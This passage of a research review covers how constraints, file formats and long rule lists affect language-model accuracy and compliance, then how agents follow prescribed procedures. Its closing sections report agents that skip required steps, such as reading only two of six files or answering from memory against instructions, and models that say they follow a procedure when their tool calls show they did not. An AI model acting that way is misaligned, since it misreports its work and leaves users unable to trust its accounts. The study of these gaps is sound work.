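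| Qwen3-32B | 91.3 | 73.9 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3 | 83.6 | 50.8 | 76.3 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9 | 66.5 | 38.2 | 64.9 |

No model kept all its successes. Those with 32 to 72 billion parameters kept between 64.9% and 82.3% overall.

In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed a primary-school problem about the total number of crabs three people had. The constraints included a minimum of 18 sentences and a ban on the word "metal". The model correctly worked out that the three had 40, 36 and 46 crabs and wrote down the sum 40 + 36 + 46, but gave the total as 86 instead of 122. It then checked the three numbers but not the sum. The ban on "metal" seems unlikely to have caused the error, but writing a long, heavily structured response might have.

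Other failures involve essentially correct solutions. In one programming task, the request specified a function's name, and a constraint required the keyword "close" in a function or variable name. Gemini 2.5 Flash put "close" into the function's name. The logic was right, but the response counted as a failure because the function no longer had the requested name. In mathematics, the scoring program rejected some correct solutions for reasons such as missing units. This was more common with models that write a chain of thought.

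The programming scores need particular caution. Five of the strongest models had exactly the same accuracy without constraints, 77.1%, which suggests that something in the tests kept them all from scoring higher.

SustainScore also doesn't check compliance on the second attempt, so a model could get a perfect score by ignoring the constraints. This makes the researchers' comparison of training methods harder to interpret. Within each of four model families, the version trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics or reasoning had the highest SustainScore in mathematics. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B scored 95.8, compared with 92.8 for the ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size. But Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B followed only 52.8% of IFEval's instructions, while the instruction-tuned model followed 87.4%, so it may have kept its accuracy by following fewer of the constraints.

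### A loss without any constraint

The constrained prompts are longer than the originals, and length alone could lower accuracy. To test this, the researchers had a language model paraphrase the mathematics prompts to the length of the constrained ones without adding information. They call the resulting drop negligible, but it is large compared with the drop they attribute to constraints. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost from its original 100%.

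| Model | Paraphrase only | Five constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.4 | 12.8 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 4.3 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 6.8 | 9.7 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 2.1 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5 | 8.7 |

On average, the paraphrase alone produced about half of the loss. The share ranges from 21% for GLM-Z1-32B to 70% for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

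Much of this loss probably comes from selecting problems on a single success. Suppose a model would solve problem $x$ under a share $p_x$ of all equivalent wordings. A problem with a high $p_x$ is more likely to pass the first test, but some problems with a low $p_x$ will pass too, by luck. The expected success rate on a second wording, among the problems that passed, is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_x^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p_x]} = \bar{p} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_x)}{\bar{p}},$$

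where $\bar{p}$ is the average of $p_x$. If half of the problems have $p_x = 1$ and the other half have $p_x = 0.5$, the model solves 75% of them under any one wording. Of those it solves the first time, it will solve only 83% under a new wording, even though the problems are no harder. It will also solve some problems that it failed before, but SustainScore leaves those out.

The results for single constraints fit this explanation. For the 15 smaller models, the average SustainScore in mathematics was 87.0 with all five constraints and between 87.5 and 90.4 with only one, depending on the type. Almost any change to the prompt seems to lower the score by about ten points, and further changes lower it only a little more. If each constraint added its own burden, five should lower the score much more than one.

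The paraphrases may contain mistakes, which would overstate the loss from rewording. Most of the six models lost 3 to 6 points more with constraints than with a paraphrase, and GLM-Z1-32B lost 8 points more, so constraints probably do interfere somewhat with mathematics. The researchers did not test paraphrases of the multi-fact questions. No model solved even half of those questions in their original form, so lucky first successes could be especially common.

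### Too much attention and too little

The same researchers looked at attention in seven models and found that wrong answers went with more attention to the constraints. For each attention head at each step, they took the smallest set of tokens $T$ that together held half of the attention weight. With $C$ as the set of constraint tokens and $N$ as the number of tokens in the context, the head's score is

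$$\frac{|T \cap C| \,/\, |T|}{|C| \,/\, N}.$$

A score of 1 means constraint tokens are as common among the most-attended tokens as in the whole context. The researchers averaged the score over the heads in the last four layers. It was higher in failed responses at most steps, and the gap widened towards the end. They suggest that excessive attention to constraints interferes with reasoning.

Li and colleagues found that reasoning lowers attention to the constraint, particularly where reasoning hurts compliance. They studied broken constraints, while this study concerns wrong answers, so both findings could be true of the same model, though they seem to conflict, if the task and the constraint compete for attention. Within an attention head, weight on the constraint is unavailable for the numbers in the problem. A model may write a comma if it attends too little to a comma ban, and get the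 sum wrong if it attends too much.

The two measures also behave differently as a response grows. Suppose a prompt has 50 constraint tokens, which make up 20% of the context at 250 tokens and 2.5% at 2,000. If their share of the most-attended tokens falls from 20% to 10% over that span, the score still rises from 1 to 4. Li and colleagues' measure has no such correction for length and tends to fall.

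That correction could explain the gap between right and wrong answers, because wrong answers will tend to have higher scores if they tend to be longer. Difficulty could also cause the extra attention, since a model that is struggling with a problem may return to the prompt more often. To show that attention to constraints causes wrong answers, the researchers would have to reduce it in failed runs and see whether the right answers came back.

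### The cost of asking for a file format

Software often needs a model's output in a fixed format such as JSON, which stores data as named fields inside braces. *Let Me Speak Freely* (2024) reported that format restrictions make models reason less accurately. The cost could arise in two places. The prompt asks for the format, which may change how the model works through the problem. The surrounding program may also enforce the format through *constrained decoding*, which rules out every token that would break it:

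$$p_{\text{constrained}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;\propto\; p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ is valid}].$$

If the output has to begin with a brace, for example, every other first token gets a probability of zero.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open and four closed models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing. They counted correct answers even when the format was invalid, so their accuracy figures measure only correctness.

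For the open models on the three reasoning tasks, the combinations of model, task, format and decoding method give a total of 144 comparisons between formatted and unformatted answers. Accuracy was significantly lower with the format in 72 comparisons and significantly higher in 4. Chance alone would produce about four significant results in each direction, so it could explain the improvements but not the number of losses.

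Most of the accuracy loss came from asking for a format in the prompt, which lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points. Enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant loss from either source, 36 already had one before enforcement.

Enforcement is worth the loss in accuracy for anyone who needs both a correct answer and a valid file. It raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. If validity and correctness are independent, the share of outputs that are both valid and correct would rise from about 32% to 51%.

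Lee and colleagues' data also show that tracking only the initially correct answers can be misleading. When the prompt specified a format, 24.1% of those answers became wrong, which would correspond to a SustainScore of about 76. But overall accuracy fell only from 61.5% to 57.3%, because many initially wrong answers became right.

Their first scoring method overstated how much formatting lowered math scores. The average loss was 10.1 points when a program extracted and compared the answers, but 6.6 points when a language model judged whether they were equivalent. The program had missed correct answers inside unfamiliar markup, and MathIF's exact matching may do the same.

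### Prompt or decoder

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about where the loss of accuracy arises. He tested three open models on 200 GSM8K problems, with five runs each. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | No format | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
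| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |

Asking for JSON helped two of the models, and enforcing it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 25.3 points. But Verma's conclusion that enforcement does most of the harm rests mostly on that one model, which Lee and colleagues didn't test. They did find one similar case, in which enforcing XML lowered the mathematics accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano by 59.4 points because the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" and did no calculation.

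Both studies tested Qwen3-8B. Asking it for JSON lowered accuracy by 9.1 points on competition mathematics but raised it by 4.2 points on GSM8K's primary-school problems, which suggests that difficulty matters. Schall and de Melo, in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, found that training matters too. In their tests of 11 models, constrained decoding often helped pretrained-only models and often hurt instruction-tuned ones on generation tasks.

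Such a comparison can easily go wrong. In Verma's first attempt, Qwen3-8B scored 27.2% without a required format, although it normally scores about 92%, because he had left its thinking mode on and its responses hit the token limit before giving an answer.

### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

If reasoning and formatting interfere with each other, separating them should help. Lee and colleagues had the models answer with no mention of a format, then rewrite the answer in the required format. Compared with doing both at once, this significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two. Turning on the models' thinking mode raised accuracy in 43 and lowered it in 11.

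Rewriting sometimes raised accuracy above that of the original free answers, by about 7 points for Qwen3-8B on the science questions. Changing an answer's format shouldn't make it correct, so the second step may have completed unfinished answers or made correct ones easier for the scoring program to find. If so, the original free answers were better than their scores suggest, and the format may reduce accuracy by more than the study measured.

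A format request may make answers worse by changing how much the model writes. Formatted responses were shorter than free-form ones 71% of the time, and correct answers became wrong most often when the format changed the response's length the most. A model given a field for its reasoning may write a summary there and skip some of the working. With thinking mode on, it can do the working before it fills in the field.

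Thinking mode helped little with writing, where there is no calculation to do beforehand. Asking Qwen3-8B for LaTeX lowered its writing-quality score by 13.7 points, from 51.5 to 37.8, and the loss was still 11.9 points with thinking on. Having the model write freely first and then convert the text to LaTeX reduced the loss to 6.1 points. Most of the loss remained when the markup was removed before judging, so the judge wasn't just penalising the look of LaTeX.

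Three of the four closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and gpt-5.4-nano, lost nothing on average when the prompt asked for a format without enforcing it. At least some models can therefore meet this kind of constraint with almost no decline in their answers. The fourth, the older gpt-5-nano, lost 5.2 points.

### Whether spare capacity explains the difference

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that how much a required format harms a model's reasoning depends on how close the model is to its limits. The model must keep track of brackets, quotation marks and fields in the same generation process it uses to solve the problem. A model with spare capacity can do both, but one already near its limits will reason less well.

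Fan compared three prompts on 100 hard mathematics problems to separate the effect of the format from that of the prompt's level of detail. The first asked only for step-by-step reasoning. The second asked the model to fill in many JSON fields, including a restatement and classification of the problem, a list of possible pitfalls and a check of each step. The third asked for the same content in ordinary prose. The table shows accuracy in percent.

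| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

On GSM8K, by contrast, the JSON prompt changed no model's accuracy by more than 4 points.

Most of Haiku's loss in accuracy came from the limit of 2,048 tokens, which cut off 49% of its JSON responses. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, its accuracy rose to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini is better evidence for competition, because the limit cut off none of its responses and raising it barely helped.

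JSON syntax alone doesn't seem to be the problem. GPT-4o-mini scored 58.3% with only two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer, compared with 59.0% for step-by-step reasoning in the same set of runs. With the full set of fields, it scored 36.3%. Separately, GPT-4o fell from 56.3% to 17.0% when the reasoning field was removed and its JSON could contain only the answer. Models trained with IF-RLVR similarly solved fewer problems when they opened with the answer.

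"Capacity" is hard to define. Sonnet and Haiku were equally accurate with step-by-step reasoning, so accuracy on the task doesn't show which model has capacity to spare. Fan points out that on problems both models solved, Sonnet's median solution took 94 tokens and Haiku's took 665. Shorter solutions are a plausible sign of spare capacity, but we risk using the term for whatever protects Sonnet. Fan also measured capacity by each model's accuracy on other hard benchmarks. Weaker models tended to lose more, with a rank correlation of 0.50 over 16 model-benchmark pairs.

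The result for Sonnet may not be stable either. When Fan reran the detailed JSON prompt, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original batch. Fan attributes this to a change in the provider's system and keeps the original figure. If the later runs are more representative, the strongest of the four models also loses about 30 points, and the contrast central to the argument largely disappears. Fan's evidence that even frontier models lose some accuracy is weak too. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on AIME problems fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, but this is a net loss of only seven problems out of 133 and isn't statistically significant.

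Yuan, Zhao and colleagues found almost no effect of format in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (2025). They tested GPT-4o on eight tasks in JSON, XML and YAML, with equivalent prompts for each format, and found no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. The 48 scenarios are 24 pairs of task and format, each counted at two levels of statistical significance. At the stricter level, format had an effect in two of the 24 pairs, about one more than chance would produce. JSON lowered accuracy at tracking shuffled objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, and YAML raised accuracy at joining the last letters of words from 94.0% to 97.7%.

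A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that there was no effect. JSON raised GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about running computer systems from 25.0% to 33.0%, which counts as no effect because it isn't statistically significant. GPT-4o also scored nearly perfectly on several tasks, where Fan's explanation predicts little loss. The formats had only a reasoning field and an answer field, like Fan's two-field JSON, which didn't lower GPT-4o's accuracy even on hard mathematics. The two studies are therefore compatible. However, the open models that Lee and colleagues tested still lost accuracy with similarly simple formats.

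The MathIF results fit the capacity explanation less well. For the four models that Fu and colleagues compared by difficulty, constraints removed a larger share of correct answers on GSM8K than on the AIME, although the AIME problems are much closer to the models' limits. Many models also obey constraints more often on easy problems, so they may be using more of their capacity on the constraints there. But that explanation assumes that obeying reduces correct answers, and across the 23 models, those that obeyed more didn't lose more.

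## Many constraints at once and left-to-right writing

A model can handle each constraint well and still rarely satisfy all of them. If it meets each of $n$ constraints with probability $p$, and the outcomes are independent, it meets them all with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.9$, that is 0.59 for five constraints and 0.35 for ten. Small gains in $p$ make a large difference. The probability of meeting every constraint falls below 50% at 7 constraints if $p$ is 0.9, at 14 if it is 0.95 and at 69 if it is 0.99.

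### When independence fails

Without independence, the individual rates only set a range. *Odds Law* (2026) gives bounds for a chain of steps that must all succeed, and they apply equally to constraints:

$$1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i) \;\le\; P(\text{all met}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i.$$

If a model satisfies each of ten constraints at a rate of 0.9, the rate at which it satisfies all ten can be anywhere from 0 to 0.9. It is 0.9 if the same responses break every constraint, as refusals might, and 0 if every response breaks exactly one. The joint rate rises when meeting one constraint makes another easier to meet, and falls when it makes another harder. For example, a high minimum word count makes a comma ban harder to follow because a longer text has more places for a comma.

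The product rule also fails if a constraint becomes harder to meet alongside others. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, gave models the same requests with one to ten compatible constraints and tried to predict full compliance by multiplying the individual rates. Their predictions for ten constraints were off by an average of 34 percentage points when they measured each constraint's rate alone, but by only 2 when they measured it with the other nine present. Failures within a response were therefore close to independent, but models failed each constraint more often when there were others. Part of the second method's accuracy is easy to achieve, though, since any low prediction will be close for a model that almost never complies fully.

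In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines of code within a length limit 97% of the time when that was the only constraint, but 2% of the time when five others were added. One of the five required a copy of the MIT licence, a block of legal text that could easily run over the limit.

Language-model judges can make the decline in compliance look smaller than it is. At ten constraints, 21.3% of responses complied fully when checked by a program, compared with 65.7% when judged by GPT-4o.

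### Where full compliance collapses

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (August 2026) measures the decline with a benchmark called Constraint Saturation Evaluation (CSE). Each prompt asks for a short text on a topic and adds 1 to 12 constraints from a list of 36 types. Numerical targets come from the same ranges at every list length, so the individual constraints don't get harder as their number grows. A program rejects contradictory combinations, and other programs check every response.

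Given $k$ constraints at once, 15 models satisfied an average of about $72.0\% \times 0.922^{k-1}$ of them. With eight constraints, the models satisfied about 41% of them, but satisfied all eight in only 5.7% of responses. The next table gives rates in percent for six of the models.

| Model | Rate with one constraint | Rate per constraint with eight | Full compliance first below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|
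| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 80.2 | 7 constraints |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9 | 66.3 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 30.2 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.4 | 23.3 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4 | 43.0 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.2 | 41.2 | 2 |

Twelve of the 15 models fell below 50% with three constraints or fewer. Many of CSE's constraints are hard even alone, so it would take more constraints to push the models below 50% if each were easier.

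The paper's fitted curve is smooth, with each added constraint removing about 31% of the remaining fully compliant responses. The thresholds in the table depend on the choice of 50% as the cut-off. The paper nevertheless calls the collapse a phase transition, a physics term for an abrupt change at a critical point.

Models also satisfied every constraint more often than the product rule predicts. With eight constraints, each satisfied 41% of the time, the rule predicts full compliance in less than 0.1% of responses, but the measured rate was 5.7%. Averaging strong and weak models together explains much of that gap, though some of it remains within single models. With five constraints, Claude 4.7 Opus satisfied 80.2% of them on average. If those successes were independent, it would have satisfied all five 33% of the time, but it did so at least 50% of the time.

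Failures therefore cluster in the same responses. The average correlation between failures on two constraints was only 0.067, but it reached 0.50 between writing an exact number of sentences and writing an acrostic, in which the sentences' first letters spell a word. One extra sentence breaks both constraints, and a refusal or a cut-off answer can break nearly all of them. Almost no pair had a negative correlation, but the benchmark had already excluded the combinations most likely to conflict.

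In the paper's comparison, the excess over the product rule is 26.4 points for one constraint and shrinks to about 1 point for twelve. With one constraint there is nothing to multiply, so that gap can only come from the baseline, which uses each constraint's average rate over lists of all lengths. The curve therefore overstates the true departure from the product rule for short lists.

### Whether scale moves the threshold

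The paper concludes that model size doesn't predict performance on combined constraints. Its best evidence is a pair of Llama 3.1 models that have the same threshold, although one has almost six times as many parameters as the other. But this is only one pair, and the sizes of most of the strongest models are undisclosed. The threshold did rise from 2 to 7 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, so some change in the newer model raised it. Performance also depends on the response length limit. Claude 4.7 Opus moved from tenth place to second when its limit rose from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens.

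Training can improve full compliance without making a model larger. In *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model score each token of a student model's response, first with the whole prompt and then with each constraint removed in turn. The differences between scores show which tokens serve which constraint, and the researchers made them part of the reward. Qwen3-4B's full compliance on the benchmark MulDimIF rose from 56.9% to 76.2%. A plain reward for satisfying every constraint raised it to 74.3%, so the new method added 1.9 percentage points.

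Current models still fail to follow every rule in a long list. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 rules at once. By 80 rules, no model produced a perfect response in any of four prompt formats. The models may still have followed most of the rules, since a model that followed each of 80 rules 93% of the time would produce a perfect response only 0.3% of the time.

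The kind of rule matters as much as the number. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, used rules that each replace one word with another in a meaningless text. Every word is a single token, and no rule affects another. GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, could follow 37 or 38 of these rules at once while making 95% of the replacements correctly. At that rate, if errors were independent, all 37 replacements would be correct only 15% of the time.

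### Pairs and positions

Conflicts can multiply quickly as constraints are added, because each pair is a possible conflict and ten constraints form 45 pairs. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) found in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* that tension between constraints was an important reason compliance fell as lists grew.

Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, measured such tension in seven models. Their 4,000 prompts asked for marketing emails, reviews and similar texts, with 1 to 20 constraints from a list of 21. In nearly all the models, reaching a target readability score correlated negatively with using required keywords. The score depends on the length of words and sentences, so a keyword like "noise cancellation" makes the target harder to reach. The effect is modest. Llama 3.3 70B met the two constraints 81% and 89% of the time,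 so it would meet both 72% of the time if they were independent. Its correlation of −0.278 would lower that to about 69%, if the correlation holds for pass/fail results.

Some pairs of constraints were positively correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another. The correlation between opening with a fixed marker and answering in JSON was −0.531 in Qwen3 8B and +0.625 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But both models passed both checks more than 99% of the time. The correlations probably come from partial scores, and they made almost no difference to full compliance.

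The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed constraints near the start of the list more reliably than later ones, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude showed the opposite pattern. Only the longest lists have a twentieth constraint, and compliance fell in nearly all models beyond 15 constraints, so early positions would look better even if order had no effect. The better results on later constraints are more convincing because they run against this bias.

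CSE avoids the problem by comparing positions only among prompts with the same number of constraints. It found almost no effect, with an average correlation of magnitude 0.029. But it reports one correlation for all models together, so opposite preferences in different models could cancel out.

### Committing to words before the end

Several constraints in CSE are hard even without company. The table shows how often the models satisfied five of them, in percent.

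| Constraint | Alone | Over all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98 | 90 |
| Avoid a given letter | 47 | 51 |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100 | 54 |
| First letters of the sentences spell a word | 99 | 50 |
| First letters of the sentences' last words spell a word | 39 | 20 |

The last two rows test nearly the same constraint, one at the start of a sentence and the other at the end. A model can start a sentence with a given letter by picking a suitable word and continuing from there, but to end on a given letter it has to steer the whole sentence towards a suitable word. Practice may also explain part of the gap, since ordinary acrostics are much more common in written text.

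An exact length and a fixed ending are harder together. Suppose the prompt asks for the answer to the pencil problem in exactly 50 words, and the last word must be "pencils". The model has written 46 words:

> Each box holds 12 pencils, and Mia buys seven boxes, so she starts with 84 pencils in total. She then gives 15 of them away to other people. To find how many remain, subtract 15 from 84. The result is 69, so Mia still has 69

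The obvious next word is "pencils", which gives the right ending three words too early. The model can't go back and insert words before it, so it can only reach 50 words with a clumsy repetition such as "pencils, exactly 69 pencils". A person revising the text would change the ending to "69 of her original pencils", which makes exactly 50 words. To write that ending in one pass, the model has to choose "of" as word 47, although nothing in the text shows how many words it has written.

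If $S$ means that the finished text meets both constraints, the ideal probability of the next token is

$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, S) \;\propto\; p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\; P(S \mid y_{\le t}).$$

Suppose the model would normally write "pencils" with probability 0.8 and "of" with probability 0.05. If the chance of complying with the instruction is 1% after "pencils" and 40% after "of", multiplying gives 0.008 for "pencils" and 0.02 for "of", so "of" becomes the better choice. A model that estimated this chance well at every step would comply even while writing from left to right. The estimate is difficult because it requires a running count and a forecast of how the sentence will end.

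Tokens make counting words harder, because a long or rare word can take several tokens and a punctuation mark may be a separate token. In CSE, where the targets were 40 to 60 words, the models hit the exact word count at most 15% of the time across all prompts.

Obeying a letter ban doesn't require planning ahead, since each word either contains the letter or doesn't. But the network receives each token as a list of numbers that doesn't spell it out, so it must have learned from its training text that "pencil" contains an "l". The gap between avoiding a word (98%) and avoiding a letter (47%) fits this explanation, but it could also arise because a common letter occurs in far more words, which gives the model many more chances to slip. A fairer comparison would ban a set of whole words that together come up as often as the letter.

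Constrained decoding can enforce a ban on a letter by blocking every token that contains it. It could also force word 50 to be "pencils", but it couldn't make the words before it lead up to "pencils".

### Thinking, drafting and revising

A chain of thought lets a model write a draft, count its words and revise it before answering. This fits Senthil Kumar's finding that thinking helped with constraints that require counting. Harada and colleagues also found that reasoning models followed several constraints better than comparable models without reasoning.

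A model can still miscount after writing a draft. In one CSE prompt, the word counts of seven sentences had to read the same forwards and backwards. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted, counted and corrected its sentences, but those in its answer had 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9 words, so two of the three pairs were off by one. Llama 3.1 405B passed by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end.

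*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* also tested three remedies on three models each. Telling the model to plan first made no consistent difference compared with an equally long prompt that didn't ask for a plan. Asking the model to check and revise its own answer raised full compliance by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but not at all for Claude 4.7 Opus.

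Other evidence for revision is positive but modest. Elder and colleagues improved compliance after the first response by up to 7 points with two constraints and up to 4 with ten. In *SWE-IF* (2025), a programming benchmark, models followed instructions better when they edited code over several turns than when they wrote it in one. Rewriting finished answers also recovered accuracy in Lee and colleagues' tests of file formats.

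The third remedy was to sample five responses and count a success if any of them complied fully. This raised full compliance by at most 22 to 24 points, whereas five independent attempts would have raised it by more than 50. The paper infers that a model repeats the same failure, but differences between prompts could also explain the small gain. If a model succeeds 60% of the time on half of the prompts and never on the rest, its average of 30% would predict 83% success in five tries. The actual figure would be 49%, because more attempts don't help on prompts where the model never succeeds.

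### Low compliance with no problem to solve

Most of these difficulties would exist even if the request had no right answer. CSE mainly asks for short essays, which have no single right answer, and full compliance still falls sharply. Long lists and token-by-token writing therefore explain why complying is hard, but not why compliance should be unrelated to correctness. If a long list of constraints also made problems harder to solve, correctness and compliance would fall together.

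In Harada and colleagues' programming tests, as the number of style constraints rose from one to six, the share of programs that worked stayed fairly stable while the share that met every constraint fell. Rules about indentation and line length probably have little to do with a program's logic.

If correctness is independent of compliance, the probability of achieving both is the probability of a correct answer multiplied by the probabilities of meeting each constraint. A model that is correct on 70% of requests and meets each of ten constraints 90% of the time would be both correct and fully compliant on only 24% of requests. Another 46% of its responses would be correct but non-compliant, even though it meets any single constraint more often than it answers correctly.

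## Finishing a task versus following the prescribed procedure

Constraints on procedure matter most for *agents*, language models run in a loop so they can call tools, such as a file reader or a test runner, and act on the results. Each run leaves a *trace*, an ordered record of the tool calls and their results. A program can often check the outcome, for example by running tests on edited code, but checking whether the agent followed the prescribed procedure requires the trace.

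### A correct edit after two files

Suppose a user tells a coding assistant, "Fix the rounding bug in the billing folder. Read every file individually before you edit anything." The folder contains six files, and the assistant takes these steps:

1. List the files in the folder.
2. Read `invoice.py`.
3. Read `rounding.py`.
4. Edit `rounding.py`.
5. Run the tests, which all pass.

The edit fixes the bug, so the run is correct but non-compliant. If the assistant had read all six files and then changed the wrong line, the run would have been compliant but wrong. The tests would give the same result if the assistant had also read the other four files and made the same edit.

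The user may still have had a good reason for the rule. One of the unread files might rely on the old rounding in a way that no test covers. Skipping those files usually does no harm, which makes the habit hard to notice.

*OctoBench* (2026) applies this distinction to 217 coding tasks, with 7,098 yes-or-no checks on the agents' traces. The rules come from sources such as the system prompt, the user's requests and policy files in the project. Tests of eight models showed a systematic gap between solving the task and following the rules.

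### Writing a procedure as rules

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) checks procedures without a language-model judge. It expresses each rule in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at every step from now on, and $\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step. The formula $\mathsf{G}(\text{search} \to \mathsf{F}\,\text{cite})$ therefore requires a citation at the same step as each search or at a later one.

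The rule for the billing folder needs another operator. $\varphi\,\mathsf{W}\,\psi$ means that $\varphi$ holds until $\psi$ does, or throughout if $\psi$ never does:

$$\forall f \in \text{Files}: \quad \neg\text{edit} \;\mathsf{W}\; \text{read}(f).$$

For each file $f$, the assistant may not edit anything until it has read $f$. The example trace breaks this rule for four of the six files. The checker needs a list of files that doesn't depend on the assistant's directory listing. Otherwise, an assistant that never listed the folder would pass automatically, because the list would be empty and no file on it could break the rule.

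Each rule $i$ has a weight $w_i$, and the compliance score of a trace is

$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \text{ broken}} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

With six equally weighted rules, one per file, the example trace scores 2/6. This score is MathIF's soft accuracy with weights added. The program can also enforce some rules during the run, for example by blocking the early edit, since nothing afterwards could repair that violation. It can't do this for a rule that something must eventually happen, because the agent might still do it later.

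### Seven models on twelve procedures

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 task templates. Each template is a procedure, such as a loop or a choice between tools that depends on an earlier result. The tools do simple arithmetic under meaningless names such as "tool_a", so the models can't rely on what they know about the world. Following a procedure correctly takes between 2 and 50 tool calls. The rules cover which tools to call, in what order, how many times and with what arguments.

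Each model first worked unaided. In a second setting, a program blocked any call that broke an enforceable rule and warned the model, but allowed the call if the model immediately repeated it unchanged. The table gives the average compliance score and the share of correct answers, in percent.

| Model | Compliance, unaided | Correct, unaided | Compliance, with blocking | Correct, with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
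| Qwen3.5-397B | 90.9 | 98.9 | 89.6 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87.4 | 43.3 | 82.9 | 40.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 89.1 | 76.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.9 | 50.8 | 96.1 | 91.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.5 | 94.4 | 82.3 | 71.1 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 61.7 | 32.5 | 71.7 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.6 | 55.6 | 86.7 | 78.6 |

Across 84 combinations of seven models and 12 templates, compliance and accuracy correlated at 0.60 when the models worked unaided and 0.73 with blocking. Elkoussy and Perez take the higher figure as a sign that enforcement moves the two in the same direction, but the table only partly supports this. With blocking, both measures rose in two models and fell in two, while in the other three compliance rose and accuracy fell. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 8.8 points in compliance and lost 23.3 in accuracy.

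High compliance sometimes comes with low accuracy, mostly for Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma-4-26B on complex templates. In one template, the model has to process each item in a list, apply an extra step to some of them and add up the results. Gemma-4-26B had a compliance score of 96.5% on this template but was correct only 6.7% of the time. The template provides no tool for the addition, so a model can make every tool call correctly and still get the total wrong.

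DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed the opposite pattern. Working unaided, it gave the right answer 94.4% of the time but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the full order of tool calls. It passed 95.0% of the checks on the number of calls and 96.1% of those on exact arguments, so it mostly made the right calls in the wrong order. In the benchmark, this is harmless when the calls don't depend on each other, because the tools always return the same result for the same input. But the same habit could cause permanent data loss if the procedure required backing up a database before deleting records.

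### From averages to single runs

Each cell averages 30 runs. As with MathIF scores, the two averages don't show how often the same run was both correct and compliant, so a developer can't use the correlation to judge whether a correct run is likely to have followed the procedure. Some of the correlation may come from easy templates that raise both averages.

Some of the correlation is also built into the benchmark, because the rules and the right answer come from the same correct trace. A model that ends a loop too early breaks the rule on the number of calls and usually gets the wrong total.

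A separate experiment by Elkoussy and Perez does classify single runs by both measures and resembles the billing example. Agents had to find where a function or class was defined in one of 16 Python projects. Their instructions were to read the source code and not to rely on memory. An answer counted as *grounded* if every file, function or other item it named appeared in what the agent had read. Qwen3.5-397B answered 49.7% of the questions correctly, but none of its answers was grounded.

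Accuracy across the models fell from 52.0% on popular projects to 24.0% on obscure ones, as one would expect if the models often answered from memory. However, popular projects also differ from obscure ones in size and complexity. The check is also strict, because a long answer fails if it mentions a single file the agent didn't open.

### Models that agree and then don't comply

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) distinguishes *process instructions*, which constrain how a system works, from outcome instructions, which specify the result. The compliance gap is the share of sessions in which a model says it follows the procedure, minus the share in which its tool calls show that it did. A model that always says it follows the procedure but never does has a gap of 100 percentage points.

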